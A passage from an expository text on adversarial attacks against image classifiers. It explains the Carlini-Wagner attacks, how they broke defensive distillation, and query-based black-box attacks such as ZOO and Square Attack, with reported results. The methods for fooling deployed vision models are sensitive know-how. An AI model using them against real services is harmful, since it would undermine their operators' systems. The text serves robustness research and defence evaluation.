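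Curvature can also make the network easier to fool. Suppose the attacker must raise the loss by 1 and the gradient has length 1. If the loss is linear, this takes a step of length 1. If the loss also has a second derivative of 4 in the gradient direction, a step of length s raises it by s + 2s², so a step of length 0.5 is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved bounds of this kind and tested the idea by training a network with a penalty on curvature alone. Against 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, the network kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for normal training. They concluded that linear behaviour near the data helps robustness, contrary to the 2014 hypothesis.

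The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. The sum behind εmn is large when the slope is steep, but a perfectly linear function can have a gentle slope, so "too linear" was a misleading name for steep gradients. The 2018 result concerns what curvature adds to a given slope, and steep gradients are common to both positions.

### Explanations based on features

Ilyas and co-authors proposed another kind of explanation in 2019, that networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that a small change can erase or reverse. For their main evidence, they altered images towards a wrong label, relabelled them with it, and trained a new network on the result. Every label in the training set looked wrong to a person, yet the network classified ordinary images correctly. The changes must have carried patterns that are useful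 on real images, which neither the εmn sum nor a tilted boundary would lead one to expect.

More recent work examines how networks store such features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, forces features to share directions, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can nudge many features that each overlap a little with a target feature, and the small effects add up, as the effects of small pixel changes do in FGSM. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops the same idea.

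Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using small models that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not alter it, so the evidence for this cause in real networks is incomplete. They wrote that researchers have reached no consensus on the mechanism.

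Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected the two ideas in the same kind of small model. He made 30 features strong and 70 faint, and treated the faint ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70 at all four settings he tried. The experiment's design partly explains this clean result. The strong features were 30 times larger than the faint ones, so an attack of fixed size overwhelms the faint ones almost automatically. He also chose the settings from a range where adversarial training was already known to drop more features. No one has tested whether image classifiers discard non-robust features in the same way.

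## The Carlini-Wagner attacks and the failure of defensive distillation

FGSM and DeepFool save time by treating the network as linear. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner built three slower attacks, one each for L2, L0 and L∞, that search much more thoroughly for a small change. They wanted to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut an earlier attack's success rate on handwritten digits from about 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks fooled distilled networks on every image they tried.

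### From a condition to a penalty

Like the L-BFGS attack of 2013, the L2 attack takes the targeted smallest-change problem and replaces the condition on the label with a penalty. Carlini and Wagner looked for a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network returns the target label, and then solved

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to every value of x + δ lying in [0, 1]

The constant c now multiplies the penalty instead of the distance, so it has the opposite effect to the c in the L-BFGS attack. If c is too small, the label doesn't change.

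The two-pixel classifier used earlier to compare FGSM with DeepFool shows where the threshold for c lies. Its score is 1, its gradient has length 5, and the attacker has to bring the score down to 0. Let f equal the score while the score is positive, and zero otherwise. A change of length s in the best direction lowers the score by 5s, so until the score reaches 0, the quantity to minimise is s² + c(1 − 5s), which is smallest at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.06, the minimum is at s = 0.15, where the score is still 0.25, so the attack fails. With c = 0.08, the attack reaches the boundary at s = 0.2, the same distance DeepFool found. A larger c gives the same answer here because f stops falling at the boundary.

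On a real network, a large c can lead the search to an adversarial example that is further away than necessary, because the first steps follow whatever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values also produced larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest c that worked for each image, trying 20 values with 10,000 optimisation steps each. The resulting change was within 5% of the smallest found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

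Carlini and Wagner used Adam for the optimisation, a form of gradient descent that keeps some momentum from earlier steps and adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally small changes but took much longer.

### Keeping pixel values valid

L-BFGS has a version that respects limits on the pixel values, but Adam doesn't, so the attack needs another way to keep them between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three:

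- Projected gradient descent takes a step and then clips any value that has left the range. This can confuse an optimiser with momentum, because the image is no longer where the optimiser left it.
- Clipped gradient descent lets the values drift outside the range and clips them only inside f. A value that has drifted far past 1 then has a gradient of zero, so the search gets no signal to bring it back.
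- A change of variables replaces each pixel value with a function that can never leave the range.

They chose the change of variables for the finished attack. The search runs over a new list of numbers u, which can take any value, and computes the image from it:

x'ᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x'ᵢ lies between 0 and 1. For example, u = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, u = 1 gives 0.88, and u = 3 gives 0.998.

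The choice mattered less than one would expect from this reasoning. Projection did at least as well as the tanh change of variables, and only clipping inside f was clearly worse. With the best loss and a random target, the average L2 change on MNIST was 3.41 for projection, 3.47 for the change of variables and 4.11 for clipping.

### The choice of loss

The loss f made a much larger difference. Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of it on 1,000 MNIST instances. The table gives the average L2 change with the tanh method, and the success rate in brackets. "Smoothed" means that a rounded curve replaces the sharp corner where the loss reaches zero.

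| Loss based on | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Margin between probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| Margin between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
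| Margin between logits, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The smallest averages in the table are misleading because they cover only successful attacks. The margin between probabilities averaged 2.93 for the hardest target because it failed on 82% of the instances, presumably those that needed the largest changes. Among the losses that always succeeded, the margin between logits gave the smallest changes and cross-entropy the largest.

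Cross-entropy works badly because no single value of c suits the whole search. For example, an attacker may try to raise the cross-entropy on the correct label, −log F(x)ᵧ. Its slope with respect to the logit of y has size 1 − F(x)ᵧ, which is one in a million when the network is 99.9999% sure of the correct label and about one half at a boundary between two classes. Carlini and Wagner's measurements fit this pattern, with an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. To make the first step worthwhile, c has to be larger than 1 divided by the gradient, or about a million. Near the boundary, the gradient is about 500,000 times larger, so with the same c the distance has little effect on the search.

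The loss based on the shortfall of the target's probability also starts with a small slope, and its working value of c averaged 10⁶. The argument doesn't apply to every logarithmic loss. The slope of −log F(x)ₜ with respect to the target's logit has size 1 − F(x)ₜ, which is close to 1 at the original image. The loss of this type in the table did nearly as well as the logit margin.

Logits avoid the problem because they change at a fairly steady rate. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial example and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. One value of c can therefore balance distance against progress toward the target class throughout the attack.

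The finished attack uses the logit margin with one addition, a confidence parameter κ:

f(x') = max( max{Z(x')ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x')ₜ, −κ )

The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With logits of 5, 4 and 2 and the third class as the target, f is 5 − 2 = 3. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, so the search then only has to shrink the change. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 higher, which makes the target about 485 million times as probable as the next most probable class. A larger κ needs a larger change, but the result is more likely to fool other networks as well.

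Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so the L2 attack can also start from several random points near the original image. Because the attack's changes to the image are small, rounding pixel values to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image can undo them. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and counted only valid, rounded images as successes.

### The L0 attack: freezing pixels

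The number of changed pixels jumps in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change δᵢ by the gradient of f at the adversarial image. The size of the product estimates how much that pixel helped to lower f.
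3. Freeze the pixel that helped least at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and stop when it fails.

Step 2 uses the gradient because a small change to a pixel can lower f a lot. Suppose three pixels changed by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and f falls by 1, 5 and 0.5 per unit of change in each. Their contributions to the fall are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, so the attack freezes the third pixel, although the second changed less. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the attack had to change 1.5 times as many pixels.

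The main earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), works in the other direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. In each round, JSMA computes how brightening each pixel would affect the output for every class. A pixel qualifies only if brightening it would raise the target class's output and lower the sum of the other classes' outputs. Its score is the product of these two effects.

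Brightening a single pixel rarely both raises the target class and lowers the others, so JSMA scores pixels in pairs. In an example by Papernot and colleagues, brightening one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but raises the other classes at a rate of 0.1. A second pixel lowers the target at a rate of 0.5 and the others at a rate of 6. Brightening both raises the target at a rate of 4.5 and lowers the others at a rate of 5.9. JSMA sets the best pair to full brightness and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on changed pixels. On MNIST it reached the chosen label 97.10% of the time, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average.

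JSMA chooses its first pixels without accounting for which others will change, and it keeps them. The Carlini-Wagner attack starts with a complete solution and can readjust all the remaining pixels whenever it freezes one. JSMA's search over pairs also becomes impractical on large images, because a 299 by 299 pixel colour image has about 2³⁶ ordered pairs of values to score in every round.

### The L∞ attack: a falling threshold

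Gradient descent works badly when the L∞ norm is put directly into the penalty form, giving c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞. The norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the norm penalises only the first. The next step may reduce the first to 0.49 while the f term raises the second to 0.50, so the search oscillates between the two and makes almost no progress.

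Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The penalty now applies to both pixels in the example at once. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the search finds an adversarial example with all changes below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when the search can no longer keep all changes below τ. Reaching a change of 0.013, the average for a random target on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions.

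### How small the changes were

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using Inception v3 for ImageNet. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average change for the easiest target, or for an untargeted attack on ImageNet, and the second is for a random target. Success rates are shown only where they are below 100%. The last row is FGSM repeated in many small steps.

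| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 8.5 / 16 | 5.9 / 13 | 48 / 410 |
| JSMA (better of two versions) | 17 / 45 | 20 / 58 | fails |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 1.36 / 1.76 | 0.17 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.96 |
| DeepFool (untargeted only) | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.0092 / 0.013 | 0.004 / 0.006 |
| FGSM | 0.22 / 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) / 0.029 (51%) | 0.004 / 0.064 (2%) |
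| Iterated FGSM | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.0078 / 0.014 | 0.004 / 0.01 (99%) |

On Inception v3, the untargeted L0 attack needed to change an average of 48 of the image's 89,401 pixels, or about 0.05%. Targeted attacks needed to change 410 pixels (under 0.5%) for a random target label and 5,200 (nearly 6%) for the least likely label. These were the first successful targeted L0 attacks on ImageNet.

The L2 attack's changes were between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than DeepFool's. The evidence that the L∞ attack improved on earlier methods is much weaker. It reached a chosen target far more reliably than single-step FGSM, but iterated FGSM came close in every comparison and found smaller changes for the easiest CIFAR-10 target. Carlini and Wagner also wrote that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel could give an ImageNet picture any desired label. Their averages support this only for untargeted attacks,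 where the average change of 0.004 is one step on the 8-bit scale. A random target took about one and a half steps on average, and the least likely label about two and a half.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the attacks on different networks and timed them, using 100 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the L0 attack changed 1.9% of the pixels and took 367 seconds per image, while JSMA changed 7.9% and took 8.4 seconds. The L2 attack took about 10 seconds and DeepFool took 0.4. On ImageNet, the L2 attack reached its target for 90% or 97% of the images, depending on how they chose the target, so the 100% success rate does not hold for every network and setting.

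Newer attacks have outperformed these three. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scored it against the smallest changes that any tested attack had found. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack scored 62.5%, slightly below FGSM with a search over perturbation sizes, and the L2 attack did not rank in the top five. The limit disadvantages a method designed for up to 200,000 optimisation steps, but the results show how much computation the search for c requires.

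The logit margin has lasted better than the search for c. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) built on it in *σ-zero*, an L0 attack that scored 98.4% in the same comparison. They add 1 to the margin loss while the predicted label is still correct and set the loss to zero once the label changes. The search therefore alternates between finding an adversarial example and reducing the number of changed pixels, with no constant to tune. A smooth approximation replaces the pixel count so that gradients can guide the reduction too.

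### Defensive distillation in four steps

Distillation was originally a way to compress networks, in which a small network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it into a defence by using two networks of the same size. The method relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give almost equal probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The defence has four steps:

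1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set back to 1.

A soft label for a badly written 7 might be 60% seven and 40% one. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to stop the network from fitting the training labels too tightly, and so make its output smoother around each image.

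Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong labels and changing at most 112 pixel values. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature tested. With distillation, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without it. Papernot and colleagues took these small gradients as evidence of a smoother network.

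### Why the earlier attacks stopped working

The gradients were tiny because of the temperature change between steps 3 and 4. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities. At test time, the softmax no longer divides them. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

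If the correct class's logit exceeds a rival's by 5, the rival is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, as probable. If the gap is 500, the ratio is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive value a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the rival's probability to zero, and usually the gradient as well. An attack that uses the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner gave this as the reason L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA used to test the defence all failed.

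Yet multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so the decision boundaries don't move and the same inputs remain adversarial. The logit margin becomes 100 times larger, but its gradient doesn't vanish, and the binary search compensates by finding a smaller c.

Carlini and Wagner's explanations for two other failures are less complete. The version of JSMA that works from logits also failed. They argued that it gives too much weight to very unlikely classes, whose logits can change a lot without affecting the label, and that larger logits make this worse. But multiplying every logit by the same factor would not change the order in which JSMA ranks the pixels, so something else about the distilled network must contribute. FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T to restore the gradients, and they wrote that they could not explain why.

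### Breaking the defence directly and by transfer

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that JSMA works against distilled networks after small changes. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and slightly changed the rule for scoring pixels. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

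The three new attacks needed no such modification. Carlini and Wagner ran them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at T = 100, and all three succeeded on 100% of the images. The table gives the average change to the image for a randomly chosen target class.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
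| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the L2 and L∞ changes an attack needed. Those changes were still small enough for the attacker's purposes. An L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by less than three steps on the 8-bit scale.

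Raising the temperature made no difference to the L2 attack. Across MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. JSMA's success rate fell steeply over the same range, so the higher temperatures had disabled JSMA without making the network more robust.

The second break used transfer, so it did not need the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and tested adversarial examples made on one against the other. The share that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they repeated the test with a distilled second network, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it, so an attacker could defeat the defence by training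 an unprotected network and choosing a high κ.

### Testing only with existing attacks

Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation with one strong attack and acknowledged that others might still work. But they wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers", because the known attacks were close to optimal for any network. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, added a second existing attack, FGSM. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, distillation at T = 100 cut its success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%. Results from two quite different attacks now wrongly suggested that the defence worked.

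JSMA had found adversarial examples for 0.45% of the MNIST targets within a limit of 112 changed pixels. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack found them for every target, changing an average of 36 pixels for the hardest targets. JSMA's low success rate reflected its weakness on distilled networks and gave almost no indication of how many adversarial examples lay within the limit.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that a defender who sees an attack fail should find out why. Here, checking the size of the logits would have revealed a numerical problem that one division could fix. In their longer paper, they recommended testing any new defence by aiming a strong attack directly at the defended network and by trying to transfer high-confidence adversarial examples to it from an undefended one.

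The inventors of the defence accepted the result. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) wrote that both transfer and optimisation attacks could evade it. They attributed its failure against optimisation attacks to gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients but leaves the errors in place. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. This time they tested it with a Carlini-Wagner style attack and with transfer from both defended and undefended networks. The variant resisted many small changes on MNIST, the only dataset they tried, but the optimisation attack could still evade it when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

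*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that methods much simpler than the Carlini-Wagner attacks, including a targeted version of the gradient sign attack, also get past the original form of defensive distillation.

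## ZOO: attacking a model through its outputs alone

The Carlini-Wagner attacks need the network's logits and gradients, which outsiders rarely have. A company that runs an image classifier on its own servers usually accepts pictures from users and returns only the results. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adapts the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to this setting, where the attacker can submit any image and read the model's probability for every class. It estimates the missing gradients from these probabilities. The name comes from zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

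Each submitted image is a query, and whether an attack is practical depends largely on how many queries it needs. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, noted that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, a million queries cost about $2,400.

### The older route through a substitute model

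Before ZOO, attackers without gradients mostly trained a substitute model and relied on transfer. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this without scores or a large training set, using only the target's labels:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
2. Query the target for their labels and train the substitute on them.
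3. For each image x, create a new image x + λ · sign(g), where g is the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave, and λ is 0.1.
4. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

Each round doubles the training set. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the queries help place its boundaries. When the team chose new images using random noise, the substitutes failed to learn.

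The team tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that had trained a digit classifier for them without revealing its design. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times to get 6,400 labelled images. The substitute trained on these images classified only 67.00% of the MNIST test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM examples made on the substitute at ε = 0.3. The rate rose to 84.24% when the team started from 150 MNIST test images instead of the drawn digits.

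Once the attacker has a substitute, making more adversarial examples requires no further queries. However, the examples transfer less reliably in targeted attacks on large models. Ilyas and colleagues cited an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred from a group of ImageNet networks.

### Recovering the margin from probabilities

ZOO minimises the Carlini-Wagner objective, ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · f(x'), but computes f from the probabilities F instead of the logits Z:

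f(x') = max( max{log F(x')ᵢ : i ≠ t} − log F(x')ₜ, −κ )

For an untargeted attack, the inner part is the log-probability of the original class minus the highest log-probability of any other class. Chen and colleagues took logarithms because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability.

The logarithm also recovers the logit margin exactly. Softmax divides every exp(Zᵢ) by the same sum, so log F(x')ᵢ equals Z(x')ᵢ minus a constant shared by all classes, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and log 0.665 − log 0.090 is 2, the difference between the first and third logits. Hiding the logits therefore gives no protection if the service returns precise probabilities. The recovery fails if a probability rounds to zero, as can happen with a distilled network, because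 the computed margin is then infinite.

### Estimating a slope from two queries

To estimate how f changes with one pixel value, ZOO raises that value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and h is 0.0001. For example, if f(x) = x³, with a single pixel at 0.5 and a larger h of 0.1, then f(0.6) = 0.216 and f(0.4) = 0.064. The estimate is 0.152/0.2 = 0.76, close to the true slope of 0.75. A one-sided difference, (0.216 − 0.125)/0.1, gives 0.91. As h shrinks, the two-sided error falls roughly in proportion to h², while the one-sided error falls only in proportion to h.

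With f(x) as a third value, the attacker can also estimate the curvature:

qᵢ = (f(x + heᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − heᵢ)) / h²

In the example, this is 0.03/0.01 = 3, the exact answer. A single query for f(x) can be reused for every pixel, so estimating the curvature takes almost no extra queries.

ZOO's gradient estimates need not be very accurate. Chen and colleagues pointed out that FGSM succeeds with only the signs of the gradient. But ZOO needs fine control over the input. The step h used to estimate the gradient is about 1/39 of the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent, so the attack as tested requires a model that accepts unrounded pixel values.

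### Updating a few pixel values at a time

An input image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries. The white-box attack uses a new gradient at every step, often for hundreds of steps. ZOO instead uses stochastic coordinate descent. At each step, it picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and updates only those values.

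Chen and colleagues tried two update rules. The Adam version keeps running averages of the slope and the squared slope for each pixel value. It moves the value by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times a step size. The Newton version divides the slope by the curvature, or uses the slope alone if the curvature is zero or negative. Adam usually worked faster and found smaller changes.

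For large images, ZOO also searches over fewer values. It optimises a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarges it smoothly to 299 by 299, and adds it to the photograph, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203. But enlarged noise can only produce coarse, smooth changes, and for some photographs no such change may work. For difficult attacks, ZOO therefore expands the search space in stages, to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels, starting each stage from the noise it has already found.

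In the larger spaces, ZOO divides the image into 8 by 8 regions and samples pixel values more often from those where the noise has already changed most. These regions tend to lie near the main object, while corners and edges usually matter less.

The untargeted attack on Inception v3 stayed in the smallest space and ran for at most 1,500 steps. It needed at most 192,000 slope estimates and about 384,000 queries, fewer than it would take to estimate one full gradient for the original image. A hard targeted attack ran for 20,000 steps and used about 5.1 million queries, which would have cost over $12,000 at Clarifai's price.

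### How ZOO compared with other attacks

ZOO performed almost as well as the white-box attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average L2 change in brackets. The FGSM rows have no L2 figure because FGSM is an L∞ attack.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, white-box | 100% (1.48) | 100% (2.01) | 100% (0.18) | 100% (0.38) |
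| ZOO, Adam | 100% (1.50) | 98.9% (1.99) | 100% (0.20) | 96.8% (0.40) |
| ZOO, Newton | 100% (1.52) | 98.9% (2.06) | 100% (0.24) | 97.0% (0.54) |
| Carlini-Wagner on a substitute | 33.3% (3.61) | 26.7% (5.27) | 25.3% (2.97) | 5.3% (5.74) |
| FGSM on a substitute | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

The substitute attacks did much worse, even though the substitute had the same architecture as the target. But they also used far less information. With five rounds of doubling from 150 images, the whole attack needs about 4,800 labels. ZOO uses full scores, and on MNIST it could take up to 3,000 steps for each of up to nine values of c. That allows 6.9 million queries for a single digit, although ZOO stopped early when the loss no longer fell. The table shows what an attacker can achieve with almost unlimited queries, but it is little help in judging which method is better when queries are limited.

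ZOO's untargeted attack on Inception v3 succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with an average L2 change of 1.20, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them with an average change of 0.37. Chen and colleagues expected ZOO to improve with more steps. They did not run a substitute attack on ImageNet, because the substitute model would have needed a capacity close to Inception v3's and a huge number of labelled images.

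The ZOO paper tested which techniques mattered by removing them one at a time from a hard targeted attack, which had to make the network classify an image of a bagel as a grand piano. The network initially assigned 97.0% confidence to "bagel" and 0.0006% to "grand piano". Another technique was to clear Adam's running averages after the first success, so that old gradient estimates would not interfere with reducing the change to the image.

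| Version | Step of first success | Final L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.43 |
| No gradual enlargement | none in 20,000 | – |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 |
| No clearing of Adam's averages | 15,227 | 3.48 |

Only gradual enlargement was essential. Importance sampling saved about 2,200 steps, or 560,000 queries. These results come from one photograph, which the team chose because the untargeted attack had failed on it, so the effects may differ in size on other images.

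### Random directions instead of single pixels

Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost by changing all the pixels in every query. Their method draws k random directions uⱼ, queries the image a small distance σ along each direction and its opposite, and weights each direction by the difference in the target class's probability P:

ĝ = (1 / 2kσ) Σⱼ (P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ)) uⱼ

The attack then moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount according to the sign of ĝ, clips the result to an L∞ budget, and repeats.

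With 25 pairs of queries for 268,203 values, ĝ is very noisy. If the loss is linear nearby and all entries of the true gradient have the same size, only about 50.4% of the signs in ĝ are correct. Across the whole image, though, that means about 2,000 more values move the right way than the wrong way. An attacker who used the same 50 queries to test one value at a time would learn the right direction for only 25 values. Under an L∞ budget, moving all the values raises the target's score far more per query, even though many of them move the wrong way.

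The team attacked Inception v3 with random target classes and ε = 0.05. With all scores available, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate one full gradient pixel by pixel. When the model returned only the top label and its score, the attack began with a picture of the target class and gradually blended in the original while keeping the target label on top. This version succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries.

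When the model returned only a label, the attack had to construct its own score. It queried the model on 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added, and counted how often the target label appeared. This raised the median number of queries by a factor of roughly 50, to 2.7 million. The attack succeeded on 90% of the 100 images tested.

The team also made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns scores for only some labels, classify a photograph of skiers as a dog. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) puts the number of queries for that image at about 20,000.

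### Random search without gradients

Later attacks stopped estimating gradients. The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) picks one direction at a time from a fixed set and tries adding it to the input or subtracting it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. It proposes a change, tests it with one query, and keeps it only if the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival falls.

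The L∞ version of Square Attack starts by covering the image with one-pixel-wide vertical stripes in which every colour value moves up or down by ε. At each step, it picks a square at a random position and gives each colour channel inside it a single new shift of +ε or −ε, so the perturbation stays at or near the maximum allowed size throughout the search. The squares cover 5% of the image at first and shrink on a fixed schedule.

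The shape matters because convolutional networks apply small square filters across the image, and a square change fully covers more filter positions than a change of any other shape with the same area. On ResNet-50, the attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per colour channel.

All the figures below are for Inception v3. The query counts for Square Attack cover only successful attacks.

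| Attack | Output used | Goal | Allowed change | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | all scores | any wrong label | no fixed limit (average L2 1.20) | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| Random directions | all scores | random target | L∞ 0.05 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| Random directions | top score | random target | L∞ 0.05 | 93.6% | median 49,624 |
| Random directions | top label | random target | L∞ 0.05 | 90% | median 2.7 million |
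| Square Attack | all scores | any wrong label | L∞ 0.05 | 99.7% | median 24, mean 197 |
| Square Attack | all scores | any wrong label | L2 5 | 92.9% | median 385, mean 1,100 |

Part of the apparent reduction in queries since ZOO comes from an easier task. ZOO looks for a small L2 change, whereas a change of 0.05 to every value of an Inception v3 image has an L2 norm of about 26. The last row is a fairer comparison. Its limit is about four times ZOO's average change, and its mean number of queries is about 350 times lower than ZOO's maximum, so most of the reduction probably doesn't come from the easier task.

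### When the model returns only a label

A service can withhold its scores, which rules out both ZOO and Square Attack. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this case in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Unlike most attacks, it starts with an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and takes small random steps along the decision boundary and towards the original photograph. It keeps a step only if the label is still wrong.

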